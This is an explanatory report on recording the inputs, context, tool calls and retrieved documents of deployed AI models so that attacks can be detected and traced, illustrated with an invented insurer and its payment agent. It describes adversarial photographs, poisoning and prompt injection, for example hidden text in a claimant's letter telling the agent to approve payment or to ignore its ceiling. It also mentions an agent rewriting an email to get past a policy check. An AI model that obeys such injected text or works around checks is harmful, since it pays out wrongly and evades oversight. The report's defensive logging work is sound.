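# Logging Model Inputs to Detect and Trace Attacks on Deployed AI Systems

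## Input logs and the attacks they are meant to reveal

An input log stores what a deployed AI model received and the context needed to interpret it. Each record covers one decision, or one step if the model works in several. The context is everything besides the user's request that shaped the output: the operator's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), documents the system fetched, results from software tools, notes from earlier work, settings and the model version. Organisations keep these logs because people attack AI systems through their inputs. A photograph or a letter can cause a wrong decision while all the software around the model runs normally, and the input may then be the best evidence of what happened.

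Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, assessed machine learning against ten classic design principles for secure computer systems. One principle, compromise recording, is that a reliable record of a break-in can sometimes replace elaborate measures to prevent it. Papernot saw a use for this in machine learning, where developers could not guarantee a model's behaviour on every input, and called for better records, followed by analysis of those records. Papernot described the design of such audit systems as "still largely an open problem". In particular, it was unclear how an analyst would tell an attacker's exploratory queries from ordinary use.

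For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on their machine-learning systems. Of the 25 that answered the question satisfactorily, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure those systems (the paper's introduction puts the figure at 25 of 28). The sample leaned towards security-sensitive fields such as banking and health care, so organisations in general may well have been less prepared. The researchers, all at Microsoft, recommended that developers identify the high-impact activities in their systems, run the attacks they feared most, and check that an analyst could trace the logged events back to each attack. Developers should then send those events to the central monitoring software that security teams already use.

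Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered practitioners' views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. The practitioners still lacked trusted standards for monitoring and found it hard to log activity across systems whose parts run in many places.

### An invented insurer

This section illustrates the attacks with one hypothetical insurer that handles 20,000 claims a day. Each claim includes three photographs of about 2 MB each. An image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, grades the damage they show. The insurer retrains the classifier every three months on past photographs and their final grades.

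A second system handles the text. It is an agent, a language model that acts through software tools, and each such action is a tool call. Claims handlers employed by the insurer give the agent its tasks. For each claim, it reads the claimant's letter, fetches policy documents from a retrieval store (a collection of documents that supplies text to a language model), and can issue a payment. The text context for each claim totals about 60 KB.

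A complete input log would therefore grow by roughly 120 GB of photographs and 1.2 GB of text every day. The text is only about one per cent of the volume, but it includes the material the agent uses to decide whether to pay.

### What a server log leaves out

The insurer's web server already keeps an ordinary log, which records the time and size of each request, how long the answer took, and a status code showing whether the server handled it without error. If a claimant uploads a doctored photograph, the log shows a 2 MB request in the early afternoon, answered successfully in a fifth of a second. An unaltered photograph would produce the same entry, because the two photographs differ in their pixels, which the server did not keep.

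Server logs can help expose an attacker who does not know how a classifier works and has to send it many trial images, because a simple count of requests shows a burst from one account. But recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's standard taxonomy of these attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). That is under two per cent of the photographs the insurer receives in a day. *Input threats*, a guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, points out that an attacker who practises on a similar model elsewhere may send no trial queries at all.

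The gap is wider with agents. Microsoft's *Observability for AI Systems* describes an email agent that asks a research agent to search the web. The research agent fetches a page with hidden instructions and passes the content back. The email agent treats that content as trusted and forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. Uptime, delay and error rate stay normal and no alarm sounds, because every component works as designed. To detect or reconstruct the compromise, an analyst would need to know what text was in each agent's context at each step and where that text came from.

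Rao and colleagues distinguish among operational monitoring (whether the service runs consistently), functionality monitoring (whether the system still works as intended), and security monitoring (whether it is safe against attack and misuse). Server logs were made for operational monitoring.

### The attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Using one is called evasion. At the insurer, a claimant edits a photograph of a scratched door so that the classifier grades the damage as severe, although a person would still see a scratch. Researchers usually study tiny, computed changes like this, but real attackers have often used cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues' examples of evasion include more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks of ID.me, a face-recognition service, in the second half of 2020. People wore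 masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently.

Poisoning means planting harmful data in what a system learns from, retrieves or remembers. Each of these gives the insurer's attackers a different opening:

- Training data: a group of dishonest garages files a run of plausible claims whose photographs and grades teach the next version of the classifier to overrate one kind of scuff.
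- Retrieval store: somebody with permission to upload policy documents adds a forged amendment that removes the payment ceiling for water damage, and the agent relies on it in every claim where it comes up.
- Agent memory: if the insurer lets the agent keep notes between claims, a misleading letter leads it to note that one garage's estimates need no second check.

Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" more narrowly, reserving "poisoning attacks" for the training stage and treating a corrupted retrieval store as a form of prompt injection. The wider meaning suits a discussion of logs better, since in all three cases the harmful material enters some time before it does damage. The documented cases of training-data poisoning matter for the insurer because they involved systems that kept learning from what strangers sent them, as a classifier that the insurer retrains on claims also does.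 Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter.

Prompt injection is text that a language model wrongly treats as instructions. It is possible because these models take in instructions and data through the same channel. The injection is direct when it comes from the person using the system, as when a dishonest claims handler types a request that gets the agent to ignore its payment limit. It is indirect when the text arrives inside a document, web page or tool result. For example, a claimant's letter might contain an instruction, invisible on the printed page, to approve the claim at once. The log will then show the harmful payment under the name of the handler who opened the claim, even though the handler did not know about the instruction.

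OWASP distinguishes evasion, which misleads a model with data, from injection, which gives it instructions. Attack categories can overlap. A forged policy document that states a false limit is only poisoning, but if it also contains an instruction for the agent to skip a check, it is an indirect injection as well.

These attacks differ in where their cause appears in the log. With an adversarial example, the doctored photograph and the wrong grade are in the same record. An injected instruction usually appears a few steps before the payment it caused, within the same claim. A poisoned training photograph may have arrived months earlier under another claimant's name, and no record of the harmful decision will contain it. Incident responders have begun to plan for these attacks individually. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure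 AI (CoSAI), has separate playbooks for poisoned training data, prompt injection, injected agent memory and poisoned retrieval stores.

### Detection and tracing

An organisation can use an input log to detect attacks while the system runs, or to trace a harmful outcome to its cause afterwards. OWASP recommends monitoring for both purposes. The two purposes have different requirements, and a log built for one may be nearly useless for the other.

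To stop a fraudulent payment, the insurer has to detect the fraud in the seconds before the agent issues the payment. Comparing many records often helps most, for instance to see whether a photograph closely resembles forty others from the same account. The insurer can make this comparison with a compact fingerprint of each image, without keeping the image itself. The standard of proof for detection is low, because a false alarm causes only a delay and takes a few minutes of a handler's time.

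Suppose that an insurer receives about 20,000 claims a day, five of which are attacks, and that its detector flags 80 per cent of attacks (the true positive rate) and one per cent of honest claims (the false positive rate). Each day the detector will flag four attacks and about 200 honest claims, so only about one flagged claim in fifty is an attack. That might be enough for the insurer to hold a payment for an hour, but not to accuse a customer of fraud.

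Tracing starts later, perhaps when an auditor questions a four-month-old payment. By then, speed hardly matters and fingerprints are of little help. The investigator needs the full record of one claim: the exact photographs, the letter, every document the agent retrieved, the tool calls and the model version. The investigator must also persuade people with reason to dispute the conclusion, such as the claimant, a regulator or a court, by showing that this input led to this payment and that other explanations fit worse. That requires confidence that nobody has changed the record since it was logged, a condition Papernot set in 2018.

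Several bodies that advise on incidents warn that this kind of evidence is easy to lose. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre tells organisations that without logs of prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources, they may find it hard to prove how an attacker manipulated a system. In its advice on responding to AI incidents, Microsoft says part of the problem is that designers protect privacy by logging little and deleting logs early, which limits what investigators can later establish. It advises organisations to settle this conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident.

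Logs need structure as well as volume. Microsoft (2026) observes that security teams can already see signals such as injection attempts and unexpected data access, but that without structure these signals do not show what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (August 2025) borrows from accident investigation and treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes. It notes that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning, that would help explain how an injection succeeded. In practice, this leaves the operator's own log as the main source.

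### Attack or innocent failure

Most wrong decisions are probably not attacks. Suppose the insurer's classifier grades a light scratch as severe damage. The claimant may have doctored the photograph. The cause may also be drift, which is a change over time in a model's inputs that makes them no longer resemble its training data. For example, a carmaker may have introduced a matt paint on which scratches look deep. There may be a sensor fault, such as a wet lens or an update to the claims app that compresses pictures too much. Or the photograph may be clear and typical, and the model got it wrong. In all four cases, the log contains an ordinary-looking claim and the same wrong grade.

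The best field evidence of how closely attacks can resemble ordinary poor-quality inputs comes from a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages (fake sites that steal passwords), which Vassilev and colleagues summarise. The detector classified images of web pages and passed those with low-confidence results to human analysts. Among 4,600 such images, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, about two per cent. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than using sophisticated optimisation, and careless photography can produce the same effects. The two per cent is not a general rate of attack, because the sample included only low-confidence cases and would have missed any evasion that the detector classified with high confidence.

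Unusual inputs are a weak guide to attacks. OWASP warns that some anomalous inputs are harmless and that some malicious ones look normal, often by design. Poisoning presents a more basic obstacle to detection. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor (a hidden trigger that an attacker plants through training data) from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

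Comparing records still narrows down the possible causes. If the app is at fault, the wrong grades should come from claimants who share an app version but have nothing else in common. If a new paint is causing drift, the errors should appear in the car model that uses it and increase as more of those cars are sold. A series of near-identical photographs from one account, each graded higher than the last, is hard to explain innocently. None of these patterns is proof, and they take time to emerge, partly because the insurer may not know that a grade was wrong until the garage's invoice arrives. Rao and colleagues report that, across the field, the correct answers needed to check a deployed model are often late, expensive or missing.

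An investigator has somewhat more evidence in the agent's case. If the agent overpaid and its context contained a line telling it to ignore the price ceiling, injection is the leading explanation. If the complete context contained no such line, a model error becomes more likely. Microsoft gives the need to distinguish injection from model error as one reason to log the full context. But an agent can respond differently to the same task on different occasions, so an instruction in the context does not prove that the agent acted on it.

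Intent is even harder to determine. A tightly cropped photograph of a car may come from a fraudster or from someone standing in a narrow garage, and the insurer often can't tell which from the image file alone. It would have to send someone to look at the car.

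## What to record about each decision

An investigator can answer a question from an input log only if the operator chose beforehand to record the field that the answer depends on. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, prove this for rules that a program can check, such as "a person must approve every payment above 2,000 euros". If no relevant record contains a field that the rule needs, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule. They concede that the result is not deep, but it matters in practice. The insurer could log a million payments and still be unable to show that a person approved any of them, because the log has no field for approvals.

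They also distinguish between covering an action and making it recoverable. A log that notes a database query without its arguments and results covers the query, but an auditor cannot reconstruct what the agent asked for or what it got back.

Besides ISO/IEC 24970, the international standards bodies' document on AI logging, operators can draw on two public lists. OWASP's list is the longer one. It includes data that tie a request to a user and session, the input and the steps that prepared it, the model version, the output and any filtering, and, for agents, tool calls and memory writes. The shorter list is the AI Telemetry Logging entry in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. In that entry, which it revised in June 2026, MITRE advises operators to log the inputs and outputs of deployed models and, for agents, intermediate steps, data access,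 tool use, installation commands and the agent's identity. Neither list includes the version of each retrieved document, which the insurer will need.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* supplies standard names for many of these fields, so different tools can read the same log. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the data that software produces about its own operation. The definitions, which OpenTelemetry has moved to their own repository, are still under development, so an operator should note which version its log follows.

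### A sample record

The invented record below covers the step in which the insurer's agent pays a claim for water damage. Each hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, is cut to its first four characters.

```
RECORD            claim-48213, step 4, attempt 1
 opened           2026-11-17 14:06:22.481 UTC (before the tool call)
 closed           2026-11-17 14:06:23.107 UTC (after the tool call)

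WHO
 agent            claims-agent-2
 acting for       handler-117, session s-90c4
 authority        up to 2,000 euros without approval

MODEL
 requested        claims-model
 answered         claims-model-2026-10-02
 system prompt    version 31, hash 7be1
 tools offered    search_policies, grade_photos, issue_payment
 settings         temperature 0, top-p 1.0, seed 42, limit 2,048 tokens

INPUT
 received         letter.html, 9,412 bytes, hash c40a
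 preprocessing    html-to-text 5.2
 as model saw it  letter.txt, 6,180 bytes, hash 19fd
 full context     58,112 bytes, hash e773, copy in context store

BINDINGS
 in-1             handler's request, session s-90c4, message 1
 in-2             step 1 result: letter.txt
 in-3             step 2 result: policy passage
 in-4             step 3 result: photo grades

RETRIEVED
 in-3             policy WD-7, section 4, version 7, hash 52b8
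                  uploaded 2026-11-03 by staff-052, search score 0.91

OUTPUT
 text             "Water damage. No ceiling applies. Pay 1,640 euros."
 inputs cited     in-3, in-4
 filtering        none

TOOL CALL
 name             issue_payment
 arguments        claim 48213, 1,640 euros, account on file
 policy check     permitted, rule P-3
 approval         none required
 result           accepted, payment 77120

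MEMORY WRITES     none
DETECTORS         injection filter 9: score 0.12, alarm at 0.80
ERRORS            none
```

The document version is the clue in this record, because everything else looks normal. The agent stayed within its authority, the injection filter raised no alarm, and the policy passage had no ceiling. But somebody uploaded version 7 two weeks before the payment, and if version 6 set a ceiling of 1,000 euros, the investigator knows which upload to examine.

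### The fields and the questions behind them

The input needs two entries, one for what the sender supplied and one for what the model received, because the two are seldom identical. The insurer's software converts each letter from a web page to plain text. A line in white letters on a white background, which no handler would notice on a screen, becomes ordinary text for the model. An investigator with only the original might miss the line, and one with only the converted text might never learn that the sender had hidden it. Photographs raise the same problem because the claims app sends a 2 MB picture, which the insurer's software shrinks before the classifier grades it. For photographs, the insurer should also record the app version so that it can recognise a faulty release.

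The identity fields establish who started the step and under whose authority. The record has to name the agent and the handler separately, because otherwise a payment caused by an injection appears under an innocent handler's name. OWASP says that general logging advice rarely covers who acted under whose authority, or which model and tools were available at the time. Nian and colleagues warn that when one agent hands work to another, a log may contain the second agent's call but omit the first agent's request, which makes the second agent look responsible.

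Timestamps are useful mainly for showing the order of events. For example, a document that the agent read after the payment cannot have caused it. Clocks on different machines differ slightly, so the sample record has a step number as well as a time.

The version fields identify the system that made the decision. OpenTelemetry has one field for the model the operator requested and another for the model that produced the response, because a general model name may refer to different dated versions. System prompts also need version records, because changing one sentence in a prompt can alter thousands of decisions. OWASP advises operators to log releases and withdrawals of model versions, and changes to prompts and detectors, as separate events.

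The sampling settings control the randomness in a model's output. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software around it picks one. The temperature sets how readily the software picks less likely words, and the seed fixes the sequence of random picks. An investigator needs these values to attempt a replay, which means running the recorded input again. The replay may still produce a different result, since OpenTelemetry describes using the same seed only as making the same result more likely.

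Logs should record more about retrieved passages than OpenTelemetry's minimum, which is an identifier for each document and a relevance score. If the insurer's forger restores the true policy document after a week under the old identifier, a log with only those fields would point to the true text instead of the forged one. A version number and a hash let the investigator tell that the document has changed, and a copy of the passage shows what the agent read.

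For tool calls, OWASP's list includes the tool's name, its arguments, the identity that called it, the target, and whether a person approved the call. It allows operators to store a hash or a summary instead of the arguments. This protects privacy, but if the account number is hashed, the insurer can test whether money went to a particular suspect but can't read the recipient's account number directly from the log. The record should also include the call's result, because a request to pay doesn't prove that the payment was made.

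Failed attempts are easy to overlook. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that drafts an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the email and then gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the rule. A log that shows no retries is also ambiguous, because there may have been none or the software may not record them. The sample record therefore includes an attempt number and states "none" for memory writes instead of leaving the field out.

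When an agent writes to its memory, OWASP recommends recording the source, the writer, the time, the part of memory affected and a hash or summary of the content. MITRE recommends recording the source of every update and keeping a history of known good versions, so that the operator can undo a bad update. If a misleading letter has planted a false note, the operator can use these fields to trace the note back to the letter.

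The output fields record what the model wrote separately from what left the system after filtering. Some operators also keep the agent's written reasoning. OWASP counts this reasoning as model output that may not reflect the computation behind the action, so an investigator may quote it as something the agent wrote but should not treat it as a reliable account of why the agent acted.

Detector scores show what warning the insurer had at the time. The insurer should record low scores as well as those that raised alarms. If it later learns that a certain kind of injected letter scores around 0.4, it can search six months of records for other letters in that range.

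### Why the context has to be logged at once

Some of this evidence lasts for years and some for less than a second. Investigators of ordinary computers follow an order of volatility: they first collect whatever will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose an equivalent for AI systems, with nine layers from the most fleeting to the most stable:

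1. Memory on the processor that runs the model, which holds intermediate calculations and which the next request may overwrite.
2. The assembled context: the full text put before the model.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit.
4. The working memory of the server and of the agent software.
5. Request and response logs, if the operator has switched them on.
6. The retrieval store.
7. Saved traces of the agent's actions, and its long-term memory.
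8. The model's trained parameters.
9. Training data and the history of how the developer produced the model.

The assembled context comes second because it exists only during a request. When the insurer's agent reaches the payment step, its software joins the system prompt, the letter, the policy passages, the photo grades and the results of earlier steps into one text and sends it to the model. The software discards this text once the answer arrives. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, an investigator can recover the context if the operator logged or intercepted it, but otherwise it is usually gone.

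If the insurer tried to rebuild the model's input from its parts four months later, the result would be a guess. The letter would still be on file, but by then staff may have edited the policy documents, the search index may rank passages differently, and a new release may cut off long letters at a different point.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that an investigator can get the most volatile evidence only if somebody was already recording it. They add that the most stable evidence, such as training data, often explains the cause best, but usually stays with the model's developer, out of reach of the organisation that first suffered the harm. The developer may also update or retire the model without notice before anyone investigates. They therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model, configuration and retrieved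 material behind it. Until that exists, the version name in the insurer's log is only what the vendor reported.

The ordering is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested the accompanying procedure on a body of real investigations. The middle ranks will vary between organisations. The insurer might keep request logs for six months but change its policy library every week, which would make the library more volatile than the logs. The context's place near the top is much harder to dispute.

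Default settings in common software hinder early capture. OpenTelemetry tells toolmakers not to record instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are large and often sensitive. Recording tool arguments, tool results and retrieved documents is also optional. An operator who keeps the default settings gets model names, timings and word counts, but not the context. For live systems with large or sensitive content, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the log. The sample record follows that pattern.

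The remaining choice is whether the agent may act before the record is in durable storage. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) notes that several published designs write their records in the background, or let the system carry on when logging fails. The stricter design gives no answer until the record is durably stored. This matters most when the system is under strain, which is also when records tend to go missing. With the stricter design, the log may list an action that never ran. This is a smaller problem, and it is why the sample record has an opening time and a closing time. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an agent's action and writing a tamper-evident record before the action ran, which is easily short enough for the insurer's payments. If the log store breaks down, however, the insurer has to choose between stopping payments and making unrecorded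 ones.

Even with a strict design, the insurer depends on one source, the agent's own log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's actions may leave no trace outside that log, and that checking a log for alterations is a different task from checking whether it is complete. The insurer can compare the log with its bank's independent list of payments. Any payment without a matching record shows a gap in the log.

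### Linking each citation to a record

Each entry under "bindings" in the sample record is a stored link from an identifier to the exact record it refers to. When an agent writes that it relied on "in-3", the reader needs the binding to know what in-3 was. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an investigator has the citation but not the binding.

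The researchers used saved runs from AgentDojo Banking, a test environment in which agents carry out tasks at a simulated bank while attackers try to mislead them. Three commercial models acted as the agents. Before each tool call, the researchers had asked the agent to briefly describe the action and list the inputs it was based on. They applied a fixed rule to 96 candidate runs, half of which had no attack, and obtained 64 usable cases. Each case had one action and one value to trace, such as the account number in a transfer.

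Two other language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then investigated each case. They had to determine whether the value appeared in the user's request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited. They could also answer that the evidence was insufficient. The researchers derived the correct answers mechanically from the complete logs.

In one case the agent read a bill containing an account number and then sent money to that account, citing in-3. Without the table of bindings, an investigator can establish that the number appeared in the bill before the transfer, but not that in-3 refers to the bill. Sonnet correctly named the bill as the cited source both with and without the table, although the evidence supported that answer only when the table was included.

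Of the 64 cases, 28 could not be settled without the table. The results for those 28 were:

| Reader and evidence | Rightly declined to answer | Supported answer | Unsupported claim | Unsupported claims that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no bindings | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet, with bindings | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna, no bindings | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna, with bindings | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

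Without the bindings, Sonnet still found every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases, so its 26 unsupported claims did not come from poor reading. In each of those claims, it asserted a link it had no way to check. It guessed right in 22 of them, probably because a short banking task contains few records. These lucky guesses make the error hard to notice, because a test that compared answers only with the truth would have marked all 22 correct.

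The bindings mainly increased the number of answers that an investigator could defend from the evidence. Over all 64 cases, that number rose from 26 to 49 for Sonnet and from 38 to 49 for Luna. The number that matched the complete log rose less, from 46 to 49 for Sonnet and from 43 to 49 for Luna.

Other remedies helped less. When Yun and colleagues replaced the identifiers with random labels to discourage guessing, Luna's unsupported claims fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26. Agreement between the readers didn't guarantee that an answer was supported either, since in 11 cases both gave the same correct answer without support. In a related comparison, adding the agent's own account to the tool log did not help the readers find where a value had appeared, and Luna's score fell from 60 to 55 out of 64 and Sonnet's from 64 to 63.

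A simple program that matched text and looked up identifiers got all 64 right in every condition, declining to answer in exactly the 28 cases where it lacked the table. The models each made between 12 and 16 errors even when they had the table. For questions like these, the insurer should use the simple program and keep a language model for drafting the explanation.

The evidence comes from only 64 cases across 13 tasks in one simulated bank, with no human investigators. The researchers removed the bindings themselves, so their figures do not measure how often real logs lack them. A binding also shows only what the agent cited, and an agent can cite one document while being influenced by another. Still, recording bindings adds almost no overhead. The insurer should write the table of bindings into each record when the step runs, and include it whenever it exports records to an auditor. The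 log should also distinguish between an agent citing nothing and a missing citation field, because these support different findings.

### Full copies, hashes, embeddings and samples

The 60,000 photographs that the insurer receives each day would take up about 22 TB over 183 days, and the text context about 220 GB. The insurer could save space by storing something smaller than a full copy, but the options differ greatly in what they would let it do later.

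| What the insurer keeps | Per day | Over 183 days | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every photograph in full | 120 GB | 22 TB | Inspect it, replay it, look for new kinds of attack |
| Every photograph as the classifier saw it | 9 GB | 1.7 TB | Replay the grade, but not examine fine detail |
| Full text context | 1.2 GB | 220 GB | Read what the agent read |
| Photographs from a random 1% of claims | 1.2 GB | 220 GB | Estimate how common a known problem is |
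| An embedding of every photograph | 120 MB | 22 GB | Find photographs that resemble one another |
| A hash of every photograph | under 2 MB | 350 MB | Confirm that a suspected file is the one received |

A hash in the common SHA-256 format takes 32 bytes, and for practical purposes two different files never share one. If another insurer circulates a doctored photograph, the insurer can check within seconds whether anyone has submitted the same file. If a claimant later produces "the original", the insurer can use the hash to check whether that file is the one it received. Both checks require a copy of the file to compare. Nobody can recover a picture from its hash, so the insurer cannot use hashes to discover an unknown attack. The match also fails if the sender crops the picture or saves it again with different compression.

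An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes so that similar items get similar lists. The table assumes 512 numbers of four bytes each. With embeddings, the insurer can find forty near-copies of a photograph even if all forty hashes differ. It cannot tell from the embeddings what anyone changed, and a very slight alteration may barely change the numbers. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so the insurer has to record which model produced them. If it changes models, it has to recompute the old embeddings from the images, which it may no longer have.

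Random sampling works for statistics but not for resolving individual disputes. If five claims a day are attacks, there will be 915 attacks in 183 days, and a one per cent sample would contain about nine of them. When a particular payment is disputed, there is a 99 per cent chance that its photographs were not kept.

A better sample keeps the photographs from every claim that a detector flags. The detector described earlier flags about 204 claims a day, so this adds 1.2 GB a day and captures four of the five daily attacks. The missed attack may well be the most instructive, but the insurer would lose its photographs unless it also kept some unflagged claims at random. Over 183 days, a one per cent random sample would keep the photographs from about two of the 183 missed attacks.

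Keeping the shrunken image deserves more attention than it usually gets. If the classifier works on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, each takes about 150 KB without compression. The insurer could then replay every grade exactly, using less than a tenth of the storage space the originals need. It would lose the fine detail and any evidence that the original looked different from the shrunken image.

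The text takes so little space that the insurer should keep all of it. However, an agent usually sends its whole context again at each step, and storing six full copies of 60 KB would turn 1.2 GB a day into as much as 7.2 GB. The insurer can avoid this by storing each letter, passage and result once and listing the pieces, in order, in each record. At 2 KB each and four steps to a claim, the records add only 160 MB a day.

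A reasonable compromise for the photographs would be to keep hashes, embeddings and shrunken images for every claim, and originals only for flagged claims and a random one per cent. Together with the text and the records, that comes to about 13 GB a day, or 2.4 TB over 183 days. An insurer of this size could afford to store even 22 TB, so privacy is probably a better reason than storage cost not to keep every original in the log. If the claims department has to keep the photographs anyway, the log needs only a hash and a reference, provided that nobody can replace the file behind the reference.

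### What organisations log in practice

Research on what to record began with source code. In *Log-related Coding Patterns to Conduct Postmortems of Attacks in Supervised Learning-based Projects*, Bhuiyan and Rahman (2023) looked for places where a log would help developers after an attack. They read 3,004 Python files from 103 open-source machine-learning projects, downloaded in 2020. They identified 54 code patterns that an attacker could exploit and a developer should therefore log, such as commands that load training images, fetch a model from the internet or read labels from a file. They then built a tool to search 278 open-source projects for these patterns and found them in 22 per cent of the files. Loading training data was the most frequent category.

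That figure measures the need for logging, not how many projects did it. It may overstate the need, because the 54 patterns include very general commands, such as the one that opens any file. The study dates from a period when the main worry was bad training data. Only two of the 54 patterns concern a finished model's predictions, and none concerns prompts, retrieved documents or tool calls.

Newer evidence covers agents but is weaker. TechIntelPro reports that a survey by TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, found that only half of enterprises can trace their agents step by step. Kiteworks, which sells products for the problem it describes, claims in *You Can't Audit What You Can't Attribute* that two-thirds of organisations run agents whose logs do not show which agent acted, under what authority and on what data. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, similarly observes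 that for agents the record of what happened often does not exist. These sources make it likely that incomplete agent logs are common, but there is little reason to trust the exact shares.

AI agents increasingly write logging code too. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) compared changes made by coding agents and people to established software projects. In 58.4 per cent of the projects, the agents changed logging less often than people did. Where both added log statements, the agents added 30 per cent more per thousand lines of code. These were ordinary log statements, and their number is little indication of whether they captured the right fields. An insurer that has a coding agent build its claims system would do well to specify the fields to record rather than leave that choice to the agent.

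## Protecting the log and deciding how long to keep it

The people with the most reason to alter the insurer's log often have access to it. In the sample record, somebody using the account staff-052 uploaded the policy document that removed the payment ceiling, and could hide the upload by deleting one line of the document's history. The insurer may also have a motive to alter the log, because it would be keeping the evidence in a case against itself if a claimant sued over a refused payment. The log therefore needs protection against the people who run it. It also contains text written by attackers and private details about customers, which make it risky to read and keep.

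### Hash chains

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted a digital equivalent of a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages. Their solution was a service that issues numbered certificates, each of which includes a hash of information from the one before. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, applied the same linking to log files on computers that an attacker might take over. *Mandato* (2026), a recent design for recording the decisions of AI agents, still uses it:

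h_i = H(h_(i-1) ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. Each hash depends on its own record and, through the previous hash, on every earlier record. The example below uses invented four-character hashes.

```
            AS WRITTEN                  AFTER AN EDIT TO RECORD 2
record 1    pay 900 euros      3fa2     pay 900 euros      3fa2
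record 2    pay 1,640 euros    b81c     pay 640 euros      e95a
record 3    pay 310 euros      07de     pay 310 euros      c4d1
record 4    pay 2,000 euros    5a90     pay 2,000 euros    18b7
```

Records 3 and 4 have the same text on both sides, but their hashes differ because they depend on the hash of record 2. If someone edits record 2 but keeps the old hashes, anyone who recomputes them will see that record 2 no longer matches b81c. If the editor replaces only b81c, record 3 no longer matches its hash, and replacing that hash causes a mismatch in record 4, and so on to the end of the log.

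This protection is weaker than it looks, because computing a hash requires no secret. Someone with full control of the log could recompute a day's chain in about a second and leave no contradiction in it. Deleting records from the end is even easier, because the remaining records still form a valid chain. Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack and consider it realistic, since an intruder wants to remove the entries from just before the break-in. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, notes that an attacker can also delete the whole log or substitute a new chain.

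The remedy in all these cases is to store the latest hash and the number of records where the log's administrators cannot change them. If an outside party holds the value 5a90 for record 4, the edited chain fails the check, and so does a chain that stops at record 3. The interval between deposits determines how many records an attacker can remove unnoticed. The insurer handles about 830 claims an hour, so an hourly deposit leaves up to about 830 claims at risk. *AuthGuard-R* suggests that high-risk systems make a deposit after every privileged action, which for the insurer would mean after every payment.

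Schneier and Kelsey added a secret key to their chain. The logging machine uses the key to authenticate an entry, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one. An intruder who steals the current key cannot compute earlier keys, and so cannot forge earlier entries. Ma and Tsudik showed that an intruder could still truncate the log undetected if the trusted machine that checks it had no record of how many entries to expect.

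Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines that are often offline. They say a machine with a reliable, constant connection should simply send each entry to a trusted computer as it is created. The insurer has such a connection, so it should copy every record at once to a store that different staff administer, and use the chain to check that copy. Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series*, a practitioner's guide, also advises moving audit events quickly to another machine. Cryptography can reveal deletion but cannot prevent it. Prevention requires storage that physically or technically blocks overwriting.

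### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inefficient for checking a single record. An auditor who holds the day's final hash and wants to verify claim 12,000 of 20,000 has to recompute every later link. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that a classic chain of 80 million events might need 800 MB of data to prove that it contains one of them. Their system, which arranges the hashes in a tree, needed 3 KB.

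In a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, the log software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. With four records the tree looks like this:

```
                 root = H(p ‖ q)
                /               \
        p = H(a ‖ b)         q = H(c ‖ d)
         /       \            /       \
    a = H(r1)  b = H(r2)  c = H(r3)  d = H(r4)
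```

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the insurer gives the auditor the record and two hashes, d and p. The auditor hashes the record to get c, combines c with d to get q, and combines p with q to get a root. If this root matches the one the insurer deposited earlier, the record was in the log at the time of the deposit and nobody has changed it since.

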